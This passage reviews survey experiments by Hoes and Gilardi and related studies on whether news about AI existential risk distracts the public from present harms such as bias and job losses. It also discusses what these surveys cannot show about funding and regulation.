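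Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar across groups.

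The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. In the third and largest, the rise was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

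One result was in the direction the critics predicted. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction. Its respondents also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

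So reading a few alarming headlines probably doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. The experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of a document that starts with bioterrorism. Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential narrative as one about AI systems that elude human control, which is different from the fear of a terrorist with a virus. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

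Other survey work suggests that catastrophe is a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a campaign group that opens with pandemics may lose readers rather than divert them.

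These surveys can't show what happens to budgets and laws. A respondent can rate existential risk higher without rating anything else lower, but a regulator with ten inspectors who assigns two of them to biological weapons has eight left for everything else. Funding decisions also depend on officials, companies and donors, whom a sample of the public doesn't represent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas leave documented social and environmental harms in a "visibility gap".

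Testing whether catastrophe-focused lists draw resources away from present harms would mean tracking grants, staff and bills over several years, and comparing agencies that adopted such lists with similar ones that didn't. Present harms could get a smaller share of the money and still receive more of it if the total grew. If a budget rises from $10 million to $20 million while the share for present harms falls from 80% to 50%, their funding rises from $8 million to $10 million.
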